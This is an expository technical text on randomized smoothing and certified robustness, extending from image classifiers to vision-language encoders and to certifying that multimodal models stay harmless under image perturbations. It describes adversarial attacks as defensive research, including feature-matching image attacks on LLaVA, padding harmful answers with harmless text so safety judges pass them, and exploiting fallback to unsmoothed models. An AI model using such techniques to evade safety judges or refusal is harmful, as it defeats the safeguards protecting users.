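Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, because it is an average over infinitely many noisy copies. The theorem is about the true probability, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out, so a developer has to estimate it and allow for the error of the estimate. Cohen and colleagues do this in four steps:

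1. Run the base model on a small batch of noisy copies, such as 100, and take the most common answer as the candidate.
2. Run it on n new noisy copies and count the votes k for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A that is correct with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the bound is above one half, put it into the formula and report the candidate with its radius. Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to be new because a class that won the first one may have been lucky in it.

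The third step is to compute the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on p_A, which is the value of p at which k or more votes out of n would occur with probability exactly α. If p_A were any lower, the probability of a count this high would be less than α. When all n votes agree, that probability is pⁿ, so the bound is α^(1/n). The table shows results for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

| Votes for A | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
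|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 9,000 of 10,000 | 0.890 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 of 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 of 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

A hundred unanimous votes certify a larger radius than ten thousand votes with 10% dissent. More sampling would hardly help in the second case, since a true p_A of 0.9 gives a radius of only 0.64. The formula for p_adv also gives A's minimum share of the votes after smaller perturbations. With the bound of 0.890, A keeps at least 77% of the votes after a perturbation of length 0.25 and at least 59% after one of length 0.5, and it may lose its majority just past 0.61.

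### What the developer has to deploy

The certificate applies only to the smoothed model. The base model can be as fragile as before, so a developer who deploys it alone has proved nothing about the product. The developer has to add noise to copies of every input in deployment and take the vote over them. The noise also has to be unpredictable, because an attacker who knew it in advance could tailor the perturbation to those particular copies.

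Predicting a picture's class takes fewer noisy copies than certifying a radius. With 100 copies of each picture, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet model took 0.15 seconds per picture and labelled 65% of the pictures correctly. It abstained on 12% because no class was clearly ahead. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on only 1% but took 15 seconds per picture.

Inside the certified radius, an attacker can't change the true winner but may be able to bring the vote so close to a tie that a system counting only 100 votes will often abstain. This is only a nuisance if a safety filter treats abstentions as "unsafe", but it lets the attacker bypass the guarantee if a chatbot falls back on the unsmoothed model whenever the vote is unclear. Certifying with τ above one half keeps the vote away from a tie, though only within a smaller radius.

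The certificate also holds only with the stated confidence. At α = 0.001, someone who certifies a million pictures can expect up to a thousand false certificates. Raising the confidence shrinks the certified radius only slightly. With 10,000 unanimous votes and σ = 0.5, reducing α from 0.001 to 0.000001 lowers the radius from 1.60 to 1.50.

Reported certified accuracies need a similar correction, because a few of the certificates behind them may be false. Cohen and colleagues derived a formula for this correction. They measured 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 on 500 pictures, and the formula gives a true figure of at least 48% on those pictures, with 99% confidence.

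### The price of a certificate

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per certificate, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture. Even when the model gives every copy the same label, going from 10,000 to 100,000 copies raises the certified radius by only a fifth. The number of copies also limits the radius at each noise level. With σ = 0.25, 100,000 copies can't certify a radius above 0.95, however robust the model is.

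For a model that writes text, each vote is a whole generated answer, which a judge may have to read. If one answer takes two seconds of computing time, 10,000 answers take about five and a half hours. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing time, which is why Seferis and colleagues studied how few samples a vision-language model needs.

Some methods can certify a model with fewer votes. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) notes that a user often wants to know only whether a picture is robust at one given radius. An easy case may be clear after a few hundred votes. But a tester who checks an ordinary confidence bound after every batch, and stops when it looks good, gets many chances to be wrong. Voráček instead uses confidence sequences, which stay valid however often the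 tester checks, so the procedure can stop early with the same guarantee. *RRISE* (2026) lists related savings, such as using fewer votes for easy inputs and reusing results from a similar classifier. All of these methods still run the base model on noisy copies.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula. It treats the network as linear near the input and calculates how the noise would pass through it, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. The reported certified accuracies are also far higher. For CIFAR-10 at radius 3.0 in L1 distance (the sum of the sizes of all the changes), certified accuracy is 81%, compared with 29% for sampled votes with the same type of noise. It is hard to know how far to trust these numbers, because the theorem requires a lower bound on the true p_A, and a probability from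 a linear approximation is not a lower bound unless the approximation's error is also bounded.

### Seeing through the noise

The noise that masks an attack also obscures the picture, which lowers the model's accuracy. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the smoothed model labelled 57% of unaltered pictures correctly at σ = 0.5, and fewer with more noise. The best noise level depends on the radius being certified. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 46% with σ = 0.5 and 38% with σ = 1.0. At radius 2.0, it was 0% with σ = 0.5 and 19% with σ = 1.0.

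Those models were trained on noisy images. An ordinary classifier, trained without noise, does badly on them, so p_A falls below one half and there is nothing to certify. Retraining is practical for an image classifier but takes a lot of compute for a large multimodal model.

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoids retraining the classifier by putting a denoiser in front of it, a second network that tries to remove the noise. The theorem assumes nothing about the base model, so the certificate still holds when the base model is the denoiser and classifier together. The guarantee still comes from the noise and the vote, and the denoiser just helps the classifier vote correctly. Denoising alone would not be a defence, and attackers soon broke earlier methods that only cleaned the input. The first denoisers were weak, and certified accuracy on ImageNet was only 33% at radius 0.5.

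Better denoisers came from image generation. A diffusion model learns to make pictures by removing noise from them, at every level from faint to total. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined one with a standard classifier and trained neither. Diffusion models also shrink the picture as they add noise, multiplying it by √α_t at step t (this α_t has nothing to do with the α of the confidence bound), so the two kinds of noise have to be matched. They look for the step at which

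(1 − α_t)/α_t = σ²,

multiply the noisy picture by √α_t, run the denoiser once and pass the result to the classifier. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy rose to 71%, and the smoothed model was right on 83% of unaltered pictures.

Running the denoiser only once is unusual, because diffusion models usually generate a picture in many small steps, adding a little new noise at most of them. Carlini and colleagues found that using many steps gave sharper pictures with invented details, sometimes of a different object, while a single step gave a blurry picture of the right object. In heavy noise, even a single step produces invented content, and at radius 3.0 their method certified 13%, although a specially trained model had already reached 23%.

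Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, worked on this problem. The denoised picture equals

x + σ · (true noise − estimated noise),

so any error in the noise estimate reaches the classifier, multiplied by σ. They searched for noise that produced especially misleading pictures and trained the classifier on the results. The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet for Cohen and colleagues (2019), Carlini and colleagues (2022) and Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025).

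| L2 radius | Training on noise, 2019 | Diffusion denoiser, 2022 | Denoiser and adversarial fine-tuning, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 71% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 54% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 38% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 13% | 29% |

Each figure is for the noise level that worked best at that radius, so no single system achieves a whole column. The 2025 figures come from only 100 pictures, so their margin of error is about nine points either way. The three-point lead at radius 0.5 could easily be chance, but the leads at 1.5 and 3.0 are too large for that. Part of the gain comes from fine-tuning of any kind. When Hedayatnia and colleagues trained the classifier on ordinary denoised pictures, its accuracy already reached 49% at radius 1.5 and 22% at 3.0.

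Two other groups improved the same method. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, 2024) uses the classifier's confidence to find pictures in which the denoiser has added false content, and leaves them out of the fine-tuning. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) merges the denoiser and the classifier into one network, which learns to represent a picture in the same way at different noise levels. The network certified 5.3 percentage points more of ImageNet than diffusion methods on average, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation. This saving matters because diffusion methods can be slow. DensePure, which denoises in several steps and takes a vote for each noisy copy, needed 52 minutes to certify one picture with 10,000 copies.

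### Why not certify L-infinity distance?

Many image attacks work within an L-infinity limit, but Gaussian noise certifies L2 distance. A change of up to ε in each of d numbers can have an L2 length of ε√d, so an L2 radius of R covers an L-infinity radius of only R/√d. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, √d is 388, so the radius of 1.60 from 10,000 unanimous votes shrinks to 0.004, or about one step on a 255-step colour scale.

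A different type of noise does better for L1 distance. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) certified 55% of ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5 with uniform noise, against 48% for the best earlier method. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other distances would have suitable noise too. In February 2020, three groups published theorems that make this very unlikely for L-infinity, though each theorem has its own conditions.

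Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, considered noise of any shape that guarantees an L-infinity radius ε for every possible base model, whenever the winner leads the runner-up by more than a gap δ. A guarantee for every base model means that no classifier at all can reliably tell the noise from a shifted copy of itself, so the noise has to be spread widely. They proved that for 99% of the pixel values, the variance of the noise must grow at least in proportion to

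ε² d (1 − δ)/δ².

The required standard deviation therefore grows with √d, and in a large enough picture the noise drowns everything else.

The result depends on the picture being large enough, because the explicit version of the bound contains a factor of 1/800. For a 224 by 224 picture, a limit of 16/255 and a gap of 0.8, the bound requires noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.5, which a good classifier can tolerate. Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of about 19. The theorem shows how the noise has to grow with the size of the picture, but at this size it doesn't rule out a kind of noise that works much better than Gaussian.

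Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, rule out more, for a narrower class of noise. They assume that each pixel value receives independent noise from the same symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ. If the two leading classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, with p₁ at least one half, no such noise can certify an L-infinity radius above

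(σ / (2√2 · √d)) · (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂).

The proof uses a base model that looks only at the sum of all d pixel values. An attacker who adds ε to each value raises the sum by εd. The random noise partly cancels out, so it changes the sum by only about σ√d. The more pixels there are, the more easily the attack stands out from the noise.

When the vote splits 90 to 10, this limit is only 1.7 times what Gaussian noise achieves. In the example with a limit of 16/255, any independent noise would need a standard deviation of at least 11, where black is 0 and white is 1. The limit is looser when the vote is nearly unanimous. Kumar and colleagues give a tighter limit for that case, but it covers only a family of distributions that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise.

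The theorem by Yang and colleagues is the most general. It covers noise of any shape, including noise that varies with the input. If a method uses only label probabilities, its L-infinity radius can't exceed a constant divided by √d, and its L1 and L2 radii can't exceed a constant. Gaussian noise reaches these limits up to constant factors.

The theorem needs a condition to exclude useless smoothing, since enough noise gives every picture the same label and an infinite radius. The condition is that for any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some base model can still tell them apart after smoothing. Yang and colleagues call this very mild, but it is stronger than it sounds in L-infinity distance. Two pictures that differ in a single value, black in one and white in the other, are already at distance 1, and an image classifier could be useful without telling them apart.

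They also point out two ways around the barrier. First, a method could collect more information about the base model than the label probabilities. One such algorithm existed in 2019, but it was a hundred times slower. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes a later one that also samples votes under a second noise distribution. Second, a method could exploit having many classes, since the theorem covers only two. Current methods compare only the top two classes, so the theorem still applies to them.

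Higher resolution doesn't necessarily make certificates worse. Cohen and colleagues note that a larger version of the same picture can tolerate more noise. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the noise, so a picture with twice the width and height tolerates twice the σ, and its L2 radius doubles. The L-infinity radius stays the same because √d also doubles.

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, are more pessimistic and state that even the upper bound on the L2 radius falls as 1/√d. The radius formula doesn't contain d, so any such loss must come from the amount of noise a picture can tolerate or from the votes under that noise. To reduce the loss, they split the picture into two smaller ones and smooth each separately. An even split raises their upper bound by a factor of 2.8, but the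 bound still falls as 1/√d.

### Patches, rotations and words

Some attacks, such as a sticker in one corner of a picture, change pixels too much to count as small in any of these distances. A defender can guard against such a patch by having the base model vote on narrow strips of the picture instead of noisy copies. For a picture 224 pixels wide, the defender can cut out a vertical strip 19 pixels wide starting at each column, wrapping around at the edge. A patch 42 pixels wide then touches at most 60 of the 224 strips. For each strip it touches, the patch can move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, so a lead of more than 120 votes is safe. This certificate holds with certainty because it involves no random sampling, but the base model has to recognise things from a single strip.

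*RRISE* mentions transformations among the extensions of smoothing. For rotations, the smoothed model turns the picture by many random angles and takes a vote, and the same one-dimensional argument then gives a certified range of angles. But rotating a digital picture blends neighbouring pixels, so two small rotations don't give exactly the same picture as one large one, and the proof has to bound the difference. Text has no angles or pixel values to disturb, so smoothing methods for prompts delete or replace words at random.

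## Does certifying the image encoder constrain what the model says?

Smoothing only the image encoder of a multimodal model takes much less compute than smoothing the whole model, because the language model has to write only one answer. The resulting certificate limits how far an attack can move the encoder's output. This limit can be enough to guarantee that a classifier comparing image and text vectors won't change its decision. It doesn't guarantee that a written answer will stay the same, because nobody has bounded how much a large language model's answer can change when the encoder's output moves within that limit.

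### When the encoder is the classifier

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. OpenAI trained them together on captioned pictures, so that a picture and its caption get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity, the usual measure, is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. To classify pictures, a user writes one prompt per class, such as "a picture of a ship", and CLIP returns the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. The output is a label from a list, so the Gaussian smoothing theorem applies unchanged.

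However, every new set of prompts makes a new classifier, which needs new certificates. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (Nirala, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) presents a faster way to produce them. Certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 noisy copies took 67 seconds. The image vectors of those copies don't depend on the prompts, so the method stores and reuses them. Certifying the same picture for new prompts then took 1.4 seconds and gave exactly the same radius, but required 205 megabytes of storage per picture. A faster variant replaces the stored vectors with a fitted bell-curve distribution, but it sometimes overstates the radius, so its results aren't certificates.

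Reusing the certificate of the most similar earlier prompt worked less well, because two sets of prompts whose text vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.98 could still have very different values of p_A on the same picture.

None of this makes CLIP more robust. OpenAI trained it on clean images, and its certified accuracy falls steeply as the noise increases. The radii also look larger than they are, because Nirala and colleagues measure them after CLIP's preprocessing divides pixel values by a standard deviation of about 0.27. A radius of 1 on that scale is about 0.27 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, enlarging the images from 32 to 224 pixels a side shrinks the equivalent radius by roughly another factor of seven.

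### Prompts that tolerate noise

In *PromptSmooth*, Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues improved CLIP-type medical models without retraining the encoders. They replaced the fixed words of each class prompt with a few learnable vectors and tuned these so that the model classified noisy pictures correctly. One version learns the prompts in advance from 16 labelled pictures per class. Another learns them when a picture arrives, with a single training step that makes the average prediction over 100 noisy copies more confident. The full method combines the two.

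The table shows the certified accuracy of PLIP, a model trained on microscope images of tissue, on a set of colon samples with nine classes. Each certificate used 10,000 noisy copies of the image.

| Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 38% | 21% | 11% | 11% |
| Diffusion denoiser | 49% | 41% | 26% | 16% |
| Prompts learned in advance | 68% | 52% | 26% | 18% |
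| Full PromptSmooth | 81% | 75% | 48% | 46% |

The 11% in the first row is also the model's accuracy on unaltered pictures at that noise level. With nine classes, we would expect this result from a classifier that gives every noisy picture the same label.

The last row has a more serious problem, because the smoothing theorem assumes one fixed base model and the full method tunes its prompts on the picture it is certifying. If an attacker alters the picture, the system learns different prompts, which makes it a different base model. The certificate would cover the altered picture only if the system used the prompts learned from the original, but under attack it receives only the altered picture. Prompts learned in advance avoid this problem. They clearly beat the diffusion denoiser at small radii but barely beat it at radii of 1.0 and above.

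Results on chest X-rays were weaker. With the model MedCLIP, the full method had a certified accuracy of 68% at radius 0.25 on a two-class COVID set. On a three-class pneumonia set it reached only 36%, close to the 33% that a model would get by always giving the same answer if the classes were equally common.

Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar (2025) extended the method to the image side in *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*. Their few-shot version learns visual and text prompts together, and they report significantly higher certified accuracy than earlier methods. Their zero-shot version adjusts the image encoder at test time with small add-on matrices, so it has the same problem if it adapts to the image being tested.

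These methods all certify against changes in pixel values. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* instead considers changes in properties such as shape, size and style, which it defines with text prompts. The output is still a prediction rather than a written answer.

### A bound on the features

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify the image vector itself, also called the features, instead of a label. The smoothed encoder adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the picture, encodes each copy and averages the results:

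f̂(x) = average of f(x + noise),

where f is the original encoder, with its output scaled to length 1. The guarantee depends on how well the features survive noise, which the Gaussian robustness score measures:

Ŝ(x) = ½ (1 + average of cos(f(x + noise), f(x))).

The score is 1 if noise never changes the direction of the features, and ½ if the noisy features are on average at right angles to the clean ones. For every picture x′ within L2 distance ε of x, the theorem guarantees that

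cos(f̂(x′), f(x)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(Ŝ(x)) − ε/σ) − 1.

This is the formula for p_adv with Ŝ in place of p_A. The argument about the worst base model works for any score between 0 and 1, not only for votes, so it also bounds how far an attack can lower the average similarity to f(x). Multiplying by 2 and subtracting 1 turns the score back into a cosine.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the noisy features have an average cosine of 0.9 with the clean ones, so Ŝ is 0.95. The cosine is still at least 0.75 after an attack of length 0.25, and at least 0.48 after one of length 0.5.

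The theorem holds only if Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) is greater than ε/σ, which makes the bound positive. The proof needs a positive bound because the cosine formula divides by the length of an average of unit vectors, which is usually below 1. Dividing by a number below 1 raises a positive value but lowers a negative one. An earlier version of the paper omitted this condition and stated the bound for σ = 1. In January 2026 the title referred to provable robustness in multimodal large language models, but in the October revision it refers to certified robustness of "deep representations", which describes the theorem more accurately.

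Most encoders have low scores because their developers didn't train them on noisy pictures. Xia and colleagues therefore add a module called the Gaussian Smoothness Booster, which doesn't change the encoder's weights. A small denoiser with about 10 million parameters, trained to restore both the original pixels and features, cleans each noisy copy before it reaches the encoder. After the encoder, a second network corrects the remaining errors in the features, and its training penalises changes to their usual mean and spread. The theorem still applies, as it does with denoised smoothing.

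They tested three encoders on 2,500 ImageNet pictures and counted how often the certified cosine stayed above 0.5. These are the results at σ = 0.5, without and with the booster.

| Encoder | Certified at L2 distance 0.25 | Certified at L2 distance 0.5 | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 3% → 94% | 0% → 37% | 0.10 → 0.46 |
| SigLIP 2 | 6% → 98% | 0% → 56% | 0.13 → 0.51 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0% → 74% | 0% → 22% | 0.01 → 0.36 |

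The booster accounts for most of the difference. Its training pictures came from the same 50 ImageNet classes as the test pictures, so the rates could be lower for screenshots or documents.

As with p_A, a strict certificate needs a lower confidence bound on Ŝ, not just an estimate from 10,000 noisy copies. At 99.9% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality would reduce an estimate of 0.95 to 0.931. The radius for a cosine of 0.5 would then fall from 0.49 to 0.41.

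### How similar is similar enough?

A certified cosine of 0.5 allows the attacked features to be up to 60 degrees away from the original's. Xia and colleagues derive limits on how similar the attacked features can become to any other vector. If an unrelated picture has features at right angles to the original's, the certificate still allows the attacked features to have a cosine of 0.87 with that picture, so they could resemble it much more than the original.

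For decisions made by cosine similarity, it is possible to calculate exactly how much similarity is enough. Suppose a system picks the caption that best matches a picture. Let a₁ and a₂ be the cosines of the picture with the best caption and with a rival, and let ρ be the cosine between the two captions. The features can't cross to the rival as long as their cosine with the clean features stays above

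γ = √(1 − (a₁ − a₂)² / (2(1 − ρ))).

The boundary between the captions is the set of vectors equally similar to both, and γ is the cosine between the clean features and the nearest vector on it. The system computes γ for every rival caption and uses the largest, which gives a certified radius of σ(Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) − Φ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2)).

The required similarity can be very high. CLIP often gives a correct caption a cosine of only about 0.3. If a rival caption has a cosine of 0.2 and the two captions have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, then γ is 0.995, and the decision is guaranteed only if the features turn by less than six degrees. An encoder with Ŝ = 0.95 gets no certificate for this decision, even though its feature similarity is certified to stay above 0.5 at distances up to 0.49. Classifiers with specially trained class vectors can have wider margins.

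Xia and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to certify ImageNet classification and caption retrieval. Their certificates cover the model's decision itself, but only where that decision is made by comparing cosine similarities.

### From features to text

A chatbot passes the features on to a language model. To certify a refusal through the encoder, a developer would need a second proof:

for all v with cos(v, f(x)) ≥ γ, R(LM(v, t)) = refusal.

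Here γ is the certified cosine, LM(v, t) is the language model's answer to features v and prompt t, and R classifies each answer as a refusal or not. The vectors v form a cone around the clean features. By the smoothing theorem, the attacked features lie in this cone, but the second proof must show that the language model refuses everywhere inside it.

Xia and colleagues don't supply that proof. They acknowledge that their certification of predictions "may not directly cover all open-ended MLLM [multimodal large language model] decoding behaviors". That is an understatement, because their theorems don't cover any decision that involves generating text.

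The certified cosines in the table are for a single vector that summarises the whole picture, but LLaVA-1.5, the open 2023 model used in many of the attack experiments, reads 576 vectors, one for each small patch of the picture. A developer could join these into one long vector and certify that. But if the 576 vectors had equal lengths, a certified cosine of 0.9 would still allow an attacker to replace about 57 of them with unrelated ones. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of a vector, which can affect the language model's answer.

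In principle, a verifier could propagate the cone through the language model layer by layer. But attention and depth cause the same difficulties as when starting from the pixels, and LLaVA's image features contain more numbers than the picture does (about 590,000 against 339,000). The cone also includes vectors that no picture would produce, so a proof could fail because of inputs an attacker could never create.

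Another option is to vote on the finished answers, which covers the encoder and the language model together. Seferis and colleagues use a judge's labels as the votes, and *SafeMed-R1* (2025) uses short answers extracted from a medical model's text. Voting on answers takes much more computation than feature-space smoothing. With smoothing, using eight copies instead of one increased LLaVA's time per picture only from 0.53 to 0.89 seconds.

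### What the attacks measured

The evidence that feature-space smoothing protects written answers comes from testing it against attacks. Xia and colleagues gave the attackers full access to the model and an L-infinity limit of 16/255. The strongest attack, FOA, alters a picture so that its features resemble those of a chosen target picture. Under this attack, LLaVA-1.5 classified 4% of pictures correctly without smoothing and 87% with smoothing and the booster. Its captioning accuracy rose from 1% to 65%, and the attack's success rate on captioning fell from 94% to 6%. Accuracy on questions about unaltered pictures stayed at 54%. When the attack limit doubled to 32/255, the smoothed model classified only 35% of the pictures correctly.

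The theorem doesn't explain these gains. An L-infinity limit of 16/255 allows perturbations with L2 lengths of 24 or more, about fifty times the best average radius in the table. At the classification experiment's noise level, σ = 0.25, the theorem would give a positive bound at that length only if Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) were nearly 100, but a score of 0.9999 gives only 3.7. Smoothing without the booster raised LLaVA's classification accuracy to 70%, although CLIP's average certified radius without the booster was only 0.12 at that noise level.

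The measured protection may also be weaker than it looks. In a separate test, Xia and colleagues attacked the smoothed CLIP encoder directly, trying to push the cosine with the clean features below 0.5. At L2 length 8, ordinary projected gradient descent failed on 80% of the pictures, while a version that adapts its step size failed on only 5%. At length 16, the adaptive version failed on fewer than 1%. Yet under FOA, which had a larger budget, LLaVA's features kept an average cosine of 0.60. The two experiments used different noise levels and attack goals, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but a stronger attack on LLaVA would probably have done more damage.

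The tasks were captioning, classification and multiple-choice questions, so they tested whether the model still interpreted the image correctly. A jailbreak gives the attacker many more ways to succeed than FOA, because it can use any features that make the language model comply, while FOA has to move the features towards one particular target.

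## Can refusal be certified by judging the model's answers?

Refusal can be certified for one prompt and small changes to one image, but the certificate applies to a vote over many answers to noisy copies of the image, each labelled by a judge. Certifying only the image encoder covers its features but not the text that the language model writes from them. Seferis and colleagues avoid this problem by voting on finished answers. They treat the multimodal model and the judge as a single classifier that takes an image and outputs "harmful" or "harmless". The smoothing theorem assumes nothing about the classifier, so it applies unchanged.

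### Turning an answer into a vote

The procedure keeps the prompt fixed and adds noise only to the image:

1. Make n copies of the image, each with its own Gaussian noise.
2. Have the model write a complete answer to the prompt for each copy.
3. Have the judge label each answer harmful or harmless.
4. Count the votes for the winning label and compute a certified radius from them, as for an image classifier.

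The model can sample its tokens at random, because the proof also works when the same noisy image can receive different labels, each with some probability.

The aim is to keep a refusing model refusing, but the judge in the experiments detects harmful text, so the certificate covers harmlessness rather than refusal. To certify refusal, a developer would use a judge that detects refusals, and the proof would stay the same.

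Seferis and colleagues use the same batch to pick the winning label and count its votes, whereas Cohen and colleagues use separate batches. With two labels, using the same batch can at most double the chance of a false certificate. A developer who only wants to certify "harmless" can avoid this increase by fixing that label in advance.

### Robot commands and equivalent answers

The same idea works for other kinds of output, such as the commands that vision-language-action models give robots in response to a camera image and an instruction. Seferis and colleagues give the example of a service robot with a short list of commands, such as "base-forward", "gripper-open" and "arm-raise". Each command is a class, and the judge only has to correct typos. This is the cleanest case, because counting a command doesn't require deciding whether it is harmful.

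However, the certificate covers one command for one camera image. A robot issues many commands in a row, and each new image depends on the robot's earlier actions. Many robots also take continuous values instead of commands from a list. *CertVLA* (2026) offers a certified defence against physical visual attacks for continuous control, with a calibration step that covers whole episodes.

For open questions, Seferis and colleagues propose grouping answers by meaning. The system stores the first answer, then asks a language model whether each new answer means the same as one already stored. If it does, the stored answer gets another vote; otherwise, the new answer starts its own group. The system returns the answer with the most votes.

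Proving anything about these groups is harder because sameness of meaning isn't clear-cut. "A dog" might match both "a dog on a beach" and "a dog in a garden", which don't match each other, so the groups can depend on which answer came first. But the smoothing theorem needs classes fixed before the sampling starts. Many open-ended questions would also produce no majority, so the system would have to abstain. Voting only on a short final answer, as *SafeMed-R1* does, avoids both difficulties but leaves the model's reasoning uncertified.

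The experiments by Seferis and colleagues test only the harmful-or-harmless version.

### What if the judge is wrong?

Let p be the true share of harmless answers across the noisy copies, and q the share that the judge labels harmless. Suppose the judge mislabels any answer with probability e, whether it is harmful or harmless. The "harmless" votes then come from harmless answers with correct labels and harmful answers with wrong ones:

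q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e,

which gives

p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e).

If e is 0.1 and the judge labels 80% of the answers harmless, the true share is 87.5%. Errors of this kind move the observed share towards 50%, so the majority looks smaller than it is. Seferis and colleagues prove that when q is above one half, p equals q at e = 0 and rises with e. They conclude that the uncorrected vote gives a valid radius as long as e is below 0.5, so a developer doesn't need to know its exact value.

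This depends on errors being equally likely in both directions, and the vote can show that they aren't. A judge with e = 0.1 would mislabel a tenth of the harmless answers, so it would label at most about 90% of all answers harmless. If all of 10,000 votes came back harmless, the formula would give a true share of 112%. The largest certificates come from unanimous votes like this, so for them the errors can be equally likely in both directions only if e is nearly zero.

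Two separate error rates give a more realistic formula. Let m be the share of harmful answers that the judge passes, and a the share of harmless answers that it flags. Then

p = (q − m)/(1 − a − m).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language-model judges. When a and m both equal e, it reduces to the formula for equal errors.

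Now take a judge that passes 30% of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one. If it labels 60% of the answers harmless, the true share is

(0.6 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3) = 43%.

Most of the answers are harmful, yet the vote would certify "harmless". The judge is wrong about only 17% of answers, far below the limit of 50%. The theorem is correct under its assumption of equal error rates, but a developer can't rely on it after checking only that a judge is right more often than not. Most answers are actually harmless only if q exceeds (1 + m − a)/2, which is 65% for this judge.

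### How judges actually err

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) measured how often four open safety judges mislabelled harmful answers as harmless, and harmless answers as harmful, using 50 answers of each kind. They then had a language model rewrite the answers as stories, which left the human labels unchanged. For each judge, the table adds the share of "harmless" votes needed for the true majority to be harmless.

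| Judge | Harmful answers passed | Harmless answers flagged | Vote needed | Vote needed for stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 45% | 53% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 12% | 46% | 42% |
| HarmBench judge | 12% | 22% | 45% | 61% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 10% | 70% | 83% |

With only 50 answers of each kind, the error rates could be off by up to 14 percentage points. Still, no judge had the same error rate on each kind. An ordinary majority was safe for three judges on the original answers, but for only one of those three when the answers were stories. ShieldGemma would have needed a much larger majority in both cases.

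In other tests, judges made one type of error much more often than the other, but the more common type varied. In *SARSteer* (2025), which defends models that accept audio, the judge wrongly flagged 43 of 500 answers and missed 3 that it should have flagged. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, the judges Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers, and Fanar's ratio of misses to false flags reached twenty to one.

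A certificate covers a single prompt, so it depends on the judge's error rates for answers to that prompt, and an average over a test set can be misleading. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. The error rates also depend on which model wrote the answers. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the HarmBench judge was correct on about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful requests and about 58% of a larger Gemma model's answers.

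Those accuracies are close to chance, but they were measured on hard cases. People labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample leaves out the plain refusals that any judge recognises, which would make up most of a certification run on a well-trained model. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, which is more worrying for certification. On some types of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

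Sometimes there is no clear truth to measure a judge against. *MUSE* (2026) compared labels for whether a model had fully complied with a harmful request, using a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The score was 0.56 between two people and 0.61 between the judge and people. Any certificate for "harmless" therefore depends on whose labels it uses when they disagree.

### Which answers the judge has to get right

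Attackers can also fool judges. Eiras and colleagues put harmless text before and after each harmful answer, and WildGuard, the most accurate judge in the table, then classified all of them as safe. An attacker might find an image that makes the model add such text to its answers.

A judge's errors on attacked images wouldn't break a certificate computed on the clean image. Whether an answer is truly harmful depends on the noisy image and the model's random choices, not on the judge. Let p be the probability that the model gives a truly harmless answer to a noisy copy of the clean image. The judge is used only to estimate p. Given a valid lower bound on p, the smoothing theorem limits how far this probability can fall for any attacked image within a given distance of the clean one, and the proof never uses the judge's verdict on an attacked image. For example, if at least 95% of answers are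 truly harmless on noisy copies of the clean image and σ is 0.5, at least 87% are truly harmless on noisy copies of an image altered by an attack of L2 length 0.25.

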